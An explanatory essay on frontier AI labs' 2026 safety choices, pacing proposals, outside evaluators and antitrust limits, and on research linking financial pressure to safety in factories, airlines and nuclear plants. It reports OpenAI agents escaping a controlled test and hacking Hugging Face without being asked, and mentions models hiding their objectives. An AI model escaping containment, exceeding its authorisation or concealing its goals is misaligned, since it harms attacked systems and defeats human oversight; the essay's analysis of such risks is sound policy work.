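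Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors carried on, so competition was part of the stated reason. It is harder to attribute the decision to fundraising, because Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days earlier and already had that money, though it knew it would need much more.

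Anthropic gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it thought one company couldn't achieve the strongest security measures alone. Both difficulties are real, and a lab that can't tell whether it has reached the point at which it promised to stop will sooner or later have to rewrite the promise or interpret it generously. But a lab under pressure also has a strong incentive to call its promises impractical when keeping them starts to cost it money.

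Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists later changes to the new version of the policy, including updated thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that could help develop new biological and chemical weapons.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is some of the best evidence that the pressure is real, since the signers work at these companies and gain little by admitting it.

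On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI capabilities should improve more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

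He proposed that every lab let outside evaluators work inside it, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Rivals agreed within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need for pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was also in favor, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia had objected two days before the essay appeared, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*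 (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so a slowdown could reduce its sales without protecting it from rivals.

Apart from Altman's promise about evaluators, nobody who replied committed to anything. David Sacks, a former Trump official and an investor, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call was an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor or to influence the election.

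Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves everyone's position, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage. But Anthropic would also have had a good reason to keep quiet, because it was about to ask the public for tens of billions of dollars, and most companies in that position don't warn that their industry is moving dangerously fast.

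On September 29, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. While Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The executives may have dismissed the warnings because they were hurrying for commercial reasons, or because they misjudged an unfamiliar danger.

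### Models that Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but said it couldn't offer the model to the public because hackers could use it to break into computer networks. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a version with guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).

Anthropic lost revenue by not selling its best model publicly for two months. But the warning also advertised the model's capabilities to potential customers, and Anthropic lost less by holding the model back because it was short of chips that summer and would have struggled to meet demand.

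In November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. He said it had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a long pause would be expensive.

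Concern about misuse is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's pause, but the company also had a commercial reason. Parekh writes that in June the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's too. A lab that expects the government to step in again may prefer to choose when it pauses.

### The six-week delay in training

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, in November. On November 30 Amodei announced that it had moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and might postpone it further. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted to protect the model's weights,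 the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to make the model more reliably do what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

That explanation closely resembles the rule Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, which required it to stop when its safeguards weren't good enough. A lab can evidently pause without having promised to, but Anthropic can also end this pause whenever it likes without breaking a promise.

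Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining and other capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic wouldn't need to do that if it only wanted good publicity for a normal gap in its schedule.

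The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the share sale had raised enough that the company could easily afford to wait. Its compute bills average about $8 billion over six weeks, roughly 3% of the cash it then had, and it can still use the chips for research and customers. The timing fits the idea that companies find it easier to be cautious when they have plenty of money.

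The money may not have caused the delay. Amodei didn't say when Anthropic made the decision, and a run planned for November could have come up for review before or after the share sale. If managers decided before the sale, they were willing to slow down while they still needed investors' money, but if they waited until it was complete, that would suggest they feared investors' reaction. The safety concerns had also been growing since the summer, so Anthropic might have delayed the run even without an IPO.

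Investors didn't object to the delay. The shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning of the announcement (Parekh 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). That added roughly $130 billion to Anthropic's valuation. One morning's trading in a new and very volatile share can't show that investors like delays, and they may have thought this one too short to matter. But it is evidence against the view that shareholders punish any sign of caution.

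### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI. The forecasters compared when dangerous capabilities would arrive with and without the pause in pretraining, assuming other research and development continued during the pause. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

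The effect is so small mainly because the rest of the research continues. Researchers can still improve existing models through later stages of training and test ideas for the next model. When pretraining starts in January, Anthropic can use anything it has learned since November, which may make up for part of the lost time.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's promises, that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment and a first step toward preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better successors without human guidance. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only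 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to see how such waits would affect when superintelligence arrives.

| Median delay from a waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days after each new model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

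A waiting period has a larger effect because each wait slows the research behind the next model, which then arrives later and has its own wait. But Gould and Bostock find that research slows only a little, because the lab keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their 126 days is about a third of a year, while Amodei hoped for a "year or two".

These figures are very uncertain, and Lifland's make the generous assumption that the waits apply to every small improvement. The figures also measure only time, while Anthropic says it delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment. The delay will have been worth it if six weeks of work stops someone from stealing the next model, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later, but those two days won't make up for security work that achieves little.

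In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that the inadequacy of the 14-day promise nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from dangerous ones, in which case fourteen days for each would add up to only twelve weeks.

### Evaluators inside the labs

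Anthropic carried out Amodei's first proposal within about a month. On October 15 it announced that it had given employee-like access to six people from the evaluator METR. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Johnson reports that SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, and the consulting firm Accenture also have evaluators at Anthropic.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to postpone publication.

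Amodei compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. He also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually want those engineers' jobs and will be reluctant to offend the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

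The published terms give outside evaluators some independence from the labs. METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, whereas Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron while auditing it. An evaluator that can publish without a lab's approval can't stop a release, but it can embarrass a lab that ignores a danger. Anthropic or OpenAI could still end the arrangement, and neither gives up much by starting it. Working with evaluators costs far less than delaying a model, helps with recruiting, and may persuade legislators that stricter rules aren't needed.

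### Attempts to bind everyone

President Trump brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia together on September 29, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and mentions possible future laws. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies taking responsibility for safety.

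The signatures show that the labs are willing to make a joint promise, but the accord doesn't limit how fast they move, so Gan expects them to keep racing as fast as before.

A private agreement between labs to slow down would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products is close to what the act was written to prevent. Companies that violate the act can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

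Safety is a poor antitrust defense for agreements between competitors. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on its members competing on price. The association had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers, which had been cooperating on pollution controls, alleging that they had agreed to hold back development to avoid competing with each other. Frontier labs could similarly abuse a joint slowdown by spending less on research while keeping their prices high.

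Labs have more room to agree on common tests or to share what they learn about dangers, since neither stops them from competing. But informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect an agreement on speed from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval doesn't excuse an illegal agreement unless Congress has authorized it. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Congress could also order labs to slow down, and complying with that order wouldn't count as a conspiracy.

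Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. That is a fair reason not to make a private deal with OpenAI, but it doesn't excuse any lab from slowing down by itself. Antitrust law allows a lab to do that, as Anthropic's own delay shows.

In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. To control the pace, he prefers to block the training or use of more capable models until their safeguards have improved, because this would give labs a reason to improve them. Lifland would rather limit the compute that labs can use for AI research, because he thinks officials can measure compute but nobody can yet assess a model's safety well enough to avoid disputes. The disagreement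 matters for funding because a lab with huge compute bills will press hard for a favorable judgment whenever the rule leaves room for one.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the promise the company had dropped in February. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI to advance faster, so the group agreed more on Anthropic's inconsistency than on what it should do instead. The sale went ahead, at a higher price than the company had proposed the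 day before.

Amodei answers the charge in his November essay. He writes that Anthropic's strategy is to show that careful practices are possible and to use competition to spread them, and he denies that the company is simply trying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading lab and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

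Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals copy Anthropic's practices but thinks they also copy its race toward superintelligence, which he considers a bad trade if even Anthropic's standards are far too low. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators within about two months of Amodei proposing them, which supports Amodei's view that rivals copy Anthropic's practices. A rival copying Anthropic's delay in training would be much stronger evidence, because that rival would be giving up time in the race.

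## What happens to safety when money runs short

Anthropic had about $250 billion available when it delayed its next training run. No frontier lab has run out of money yet, so the best evidence on how a shortage affects safety comes from factories, airlines and nuclear plants, where researchers can count accidents.

### Injuries at companies under financial pressure

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched US injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 cents per dollar of assets (one standard deviation), injury rates were 5.6% higher the next year, or about one extra injury a year for every 400 workers.

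Indebted companies may simply have worse managers, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with profits abroad gained | 8.7% fewer injuries |
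| Credit freeze, 2007–2008 | Companies with large debts falling due lost | 11.9% more injuries |
| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Oil companies' other businesses gained when prices rose | 8.4% fewer injuries |

The credit freeze is the weakest test, because injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before it. The oil test covers only 19 oil companies. But any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events.

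Cohn and Wardlaw think safety budgets are easy to cut because the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. This is even more true of a lab's research on preventing catastrophes than of a factory's training program.

Lenders can add to the pressure. Loan contracts contain conditions called covenants, such as a limit on further borrowing, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more control. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that workplaces become more dangerous after a company breaks a covenant, as lenders push to cut costs.

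A company can also be under pressure without being short of cash. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011 to compare companies that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that only just made the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After adjusting for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher at companies that only just made the forecast.

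Injuries were more common where these companies had cut optional spending or got more output from each worker. Caskey and Ozel add in a summary of the research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), that the link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at companies with large government contracts. Governments often refuse bids from companies with poor safety records.

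Anthropic has had to worry about quarterly forecasts only since its shares began trading in November. If it expects to fall slightly short one quarter, releasing a model two weeks early could make up the difference. A lab with no public shareholders has less reason to care exactly which week it releases a model.

### Airlines with thin profits

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it doesn't just reflect some airlines having better managers.

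The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. This may be because big airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year, or because federal inspectors leave them less freedom to cut spending on safety.

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, later studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which profits differed from the airline's goal. This fits Caskey and Ozel's result, since a manager gains most from skipping a repair when the target is just within reach. It fits less well with the idea that the companies in the worst trouble are always the most dangerous.

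### Nuclear plants that became safer

From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved.

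In an earlier version in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), Hausman estimated that the sales led to 17% fewer unplanned power changes, 46% fewer fires and 35% fewer serious enforcement actions. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could rule out even a moderate increase.

The new owners had a strong reason to avoid breakdowns. Running a nuclear plant cost about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 4.05 cents for a fossil-fuel plant. If the fossil-fuel plant's cost sets the market price, a large 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs, and loses that amount each day it is shut down. Utilities had been able to pass much of this loss on to customers, but the new owners couldn't.

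The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also order an unsafe plant to close, which made neglect expensive even if nothing broke. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) warns that the result might not hold under a weaker regulator, or at a plant about to close permanently, whose owner has no future profits to protect. The study also could not measure the chance of a meltdown directly.

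These plants were under pressure to make money but had plenty of it, so the result doesn't contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's. It shows that a profit motive can improve safety when accidents stop sales.

| | Who can stop unsafe operations | How soon harm is visible | What a stoppage costs the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workplaces | Inspectors, who visit few sites each year | Quickly, one worker at a time | Often little |
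| Airlines | Federal aviation regulators | Immediately after a crash | Lost fares and worried passengers |
| Nuclear plants | A regulator with inspectors on site | Quickly for malfunctions; a meltdown may come without warning | About $450,000 a day in the example above |
| Frontier labs | No dedicated regulator, though the US government has taken models off sale | Quickly for everyday errors; a catastrophe may come without warning | Up to $185 million a day at Anthropic |

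The last figure is Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A lab therefore has a strong reason to prevent failures that would take its models offline. But it keeps earning revenue from a model that has become better at hiding its objectives, and the evaluators inside the labs can't order anyone to stop. An AI regulator with the power to order a stop would bring labs closer to the nuclear case.

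### Why owners near failure may gamble

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, however much the company owes. Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why this can make owners reckless when most of the money at stake is borrowed. Nobody would lend $100 million to an entrepreneur who had put in only $10,000, because the entrepreneur could bet it all on a long shot, keep most of the winnings and leave the lender with most of the losses. They compare the entrepreneur's position to playing poker with borrowed money.

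A hypothetical lab has $20 billion and must repay $18 billion next year. If it tests its next model carefully, it will still have $20 billion. If it rushes the model out, it has a 20% chance of ending up with $50 billion and an 80% chance of ending up with $5 billion. Rushing leaves $14 billion on average, $6 billion less than careful testing. The table shows who bears that loss, and what changes if the lab starts with $60 billion and could gain or lose the same amounts.

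| Average result ($ billion) | Owners | Creditors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with $20 billion, careful | 2.0 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Lab with $20 billion, rushed | 6.4 | 7.6 | 14.0 |
| Lab with $60 billion, careful | 42.0 | 18.0 | 60.0 |
| Lab with $60 billion, rushed | 36.0 | 18.0 | 54.0 |

Rushing more than triples the expected wealth of the poorer lab's owners, at their creditors' expense. The richer lab's owners would bear the whole $6 billion loss themselves, so they prefer to be careful. With these numbers, owners no longer gain by rushing once the lab has more than $25.5 billion.

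The public can lose too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rushed release not only fails but also causes an accident that does $200 billion of damage, for an expected harm of $10 billion. The poorer lab's owners can ignore this harm, because they would lose everything in those cases anyway. The richer lab's owners would lose their remaining $27 billion in an accident, which gives them some reason to care but covers only a fraction of the damage.

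Lenders can anticipate this, and Jensen and Meckling expected them to charge more or write restrictions into the contract. But they thought lenders would have to run the company themselves to be almost fully protected. Higher charges can also make a struggling borrower more desperate. Anthropic would face higher charges if it breached its agreement with Broadcom.

### When this would apply to a lab

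Owners' willingness to risk safety depends on how much they would still have if the lab were careful. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion at the IPO, even after allowing for its compute commitments, so its shareholders have far too much to lose to behave like the owners of the poorer lab. Its cash also covers several years of payments, so it doesn't need the next model to succeed immediately.

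Shareholders could become more willing to accept risky releases if sales stalled and the share price collapsed. If Anthropic's shares were worth only $50 billion when its larger bills in later years came due, shareholders could find a release that might restore growth attractive, even if it was more likely to ruin the company. OpenAI could reach that point sooner because its losses are much larger. Either lab could postpone the problem by renegotiating contracts or canceling the less binding ones.

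Founders may not act purely as shareholders, because if their lab goes bankrupt they also lose their jobs, their reputations and, in Anthropic's case, the mission they say they started the company for. Some of them would rather sell to a competitor than take a reckless chance. Madsen's results for airlines also suggest that very bad years can make managers more careful.

Plenty of cash is a much weaker safeguard against catastrophes that harm the public. Trout calls a company "judgment-proof" when it doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. If a lab worth $1.5 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most 30% of the cost of the damage. This problem exists even in the best of times, and a crash would make it worse.

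### Would a crash make labs safer?

In an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Remmelt argued that a crash would be an opportunity because executives short of money and attention would struggle to fight new restrictions, journalists would turn against the industry, and the public would be angry about the waste. Remmelt also expected people to ridicule anyone who still warned about powerful AI, and therefore wanted a broader movement, including artists, environmentalists and others with complaints against AI companies, to lead the campaign for restrictions.

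A crash could plausibly weaken the labs politically, but anger at wasted money doesn't necessarily produce safety rules. Legislators might conclude that the technology had failed and needed no rules. Labs in financial trouble could also argue, with some justification, that expensive testing would put them out of business.

Readers of the post disagreed about what would happen to the labs. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that a lab can cut training and research at short notice, while data centers need years of use to repay their cost, so he expected a slowdown to hurt cloud companies most and make compute cheap for everyone else. His argument fit labs better in 2025 than it does now, because long contracts would keep Anthropic paying prices set during the boom.

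Remmelt saw a different danger in cheap compute after a crash. Without investors pressing for products, researchers would have time and chips to try new designs, and might find one that needs much less data and compute, even if the crash slowed progress with today's methods.

Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that a lab short of cash would cut safety work early. But cutting safety research wouldn't save much, since Anthropic's used an estimated $440 million of compute in the third quarter, less than 3% of revenue. Shortening the tests before a release might be more tempting. If delaying a model by a month cost Anthropic a tenth of that month's sales, it would lose about $570 million in revenue, more than it spent on safety compute in the quarter, so outsiders have as much reason to watch testing times as layoffs.

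A lab short of money might also keep customers it would otherwise turn away. Anthropic can afford to give up the revenue it gets from people who break its rules. A lab about to miss a payment would find it much harder to give up that revenue, and would have more reason to release powerful agents before it understood how they might fail.

Weaker labs would probably disappear, but their researchers and models would not. Knight Lee, another of Remmelt's readers, expected larger companies to buy the failed labs, with Microsoft perhaps absorbing OpenAI, and people to keep using AI as before. Mitchell Porter thought Google would be the least vulnerable because it has so much other income. Matsuoka, who puts the probability of a crash scenario at 25%, also expects established companies to keep their advantage. In 2026, companies that have already paid off older chips can run models for about a third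 of what a newcomer pays, and Matsuoka expects a large gap to remain through 2030.

Fewer labs could mean less pressure to race, as in Gan's model. But a takeover could also end the protections that OpenAI and Anthropic built into their ownership. A buyer has no obvious reason to keep Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's powers. The effect on safety would depend heavily on the buyer, since the Future of Life Institute grades some likely buyers higher on safety than others.

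Governments could also continue AI work if private companies stopped. Matsuoka notes that national laboratories and other public bodies buy computers for their own missions and don't need AI sales to pay for them. Porter makes a similar point about China, where the leading labs either belong to the largest technology companies or have their backing. A crash limited to American share prices could therefore slow the most closely watched labs and leave less open ones running.

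### How long a crash would delay advanced AI

Todd, a founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, guessed in 2024 that a 50% fall in AI share prices might push his estimate for the arrival of transformative AI back by a couple of years. This is only a rough guide, especially now that labs use AI for much of their own research.

The length of the delay depends more on how quickly investors come back than on how far spending falls at first. For example, if a lab's spending on compute fell by half, stayed there for a year and then resumed fourfold yearly growth like Anthropic's, the lab would reach each later level of spending 18 months later than it would have without the crash. If a glut also halved the price of compute, the delay in the amount of compute it could buy would be a year. But if spending only doubled each year after that flat year, the lab would need six years instead of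 two to reach 16 times its original spending.

AI progress might not slow as soon as funding falls. One reader of Todd's article suggested that cuts in capital expenditure could take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. Another expected a crash to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. A good reason to expect this is that each new generation of frontier models needs enormous new spending on training, whereas people could keep building websites over cables already in the ground.

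If a crash slowed AI development, the extra time would help safety only if safety research continued. A lab that stops both capability and safety research for a year resumes with much the same problems. A crash that reduced spending on training but left safety teams intact would be far more useful, but nothing about a crash makes that outcome likely.

### Safety groups that depend on AI wealth

Many safety groups outside the labs could lose funding at the same time as the labs. Todd warned that many AI safety donors' wealth rises and falls with AI shares. He cited Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and other donors with stakes in Anthropic. Todd believed Good Ventures still held shares in Meta. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is also a major donor to AI safety.

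Anthropic's success has increased this dependence. The shares that its seven founders have pledged to give away were worth about $112 billion at the IPO price. Not all of that will go to AI safety, but even a small part could transform a field with so few researchers. A donor who holds $10 billion of lab shares and gives away 5% a year can provide $500 million, but only $200 million if the shares fall by 60%. Limits on selling after the IPO may also stop founders and early investors from protecting their planned donations.

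When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised, including some for AI safety. Todd expected an AI crash to do less damage, but advised organizations to plan for one. Losing METR would be especially awkward, because donations keep its evaluators independent of the labs.

Donors also have a conflict of interest while AI share prices are high, because a group that campaigns for a pause is asking them to support something that could destroy much of their wealth. Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have the most to give if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes more urgent. This is sensible if rapid progress and high share prices go together, but it fails if a crash wipes out the donations while the best-funded companies and governments keep developing AI.

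### Government rescue

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the US government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, and Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said other companies would replace any lab that failed.

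Such statements are easy to make before a crisis. One reader of Remmelt's post, on another forum, thought the government would give AI companies nearly any amount they needed before 2029. Remmelt disagreed, but would reconsider if military contracts grew quickly or if the government offered funding on the scale of the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion 2022 law that supports American chipmaking and research. The government has a stronger case for rescuing a lab if the armed forces depend on its models or if its failure would bring down lenders.

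Expecting a rescue could do harm even if no rescue came. Economists call this charity hazard, and Trout lists it among the reasons a lab might take too little care. In the earlier example, creditors expect to lose $10.4 billion from the rushed release, so they have good reason to prevent it. If they believed the government would repay them, they could stop worrying, lend more cheaply and leave taxpayers with the loss.

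In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers and researchers warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a wider slowdown. They compare this to what happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism coverage, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. They think the most extreme AI risks may require government backing, special liability rules and a mutual insurer owned jointly by the labs.

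US nuclear law has for decades combined private insurance, shared liability and government backing. When Hausman wrote, each operator had to buy $375 million of private insurance, and after an accident the owner of every reactor could owe about $112 million more. With 104 reactors, that came to roughly $12 billion before the government had to pay. The owners therefore had a reason to monitor each other, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island they had founded an industry body to inspect plants. But the operators also had a regulator that could shut them down, and a bailout of AI labs wouldn't automatically create one.

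A government that rescued a lab could set conditions, as the Obama administration did in 2009 when it rescued General Motors and forced out the chief executive. It could require the lab to accept inspectors with the power to stop a release, or to keep its safety teams while it cut other costs. Officials would have to prepare those terms in advance, because during a crisis they would be under pressure to save jobs and calm lenders within days. But they might want the lab to work faster if they saved it mainly to stay ahead of China.
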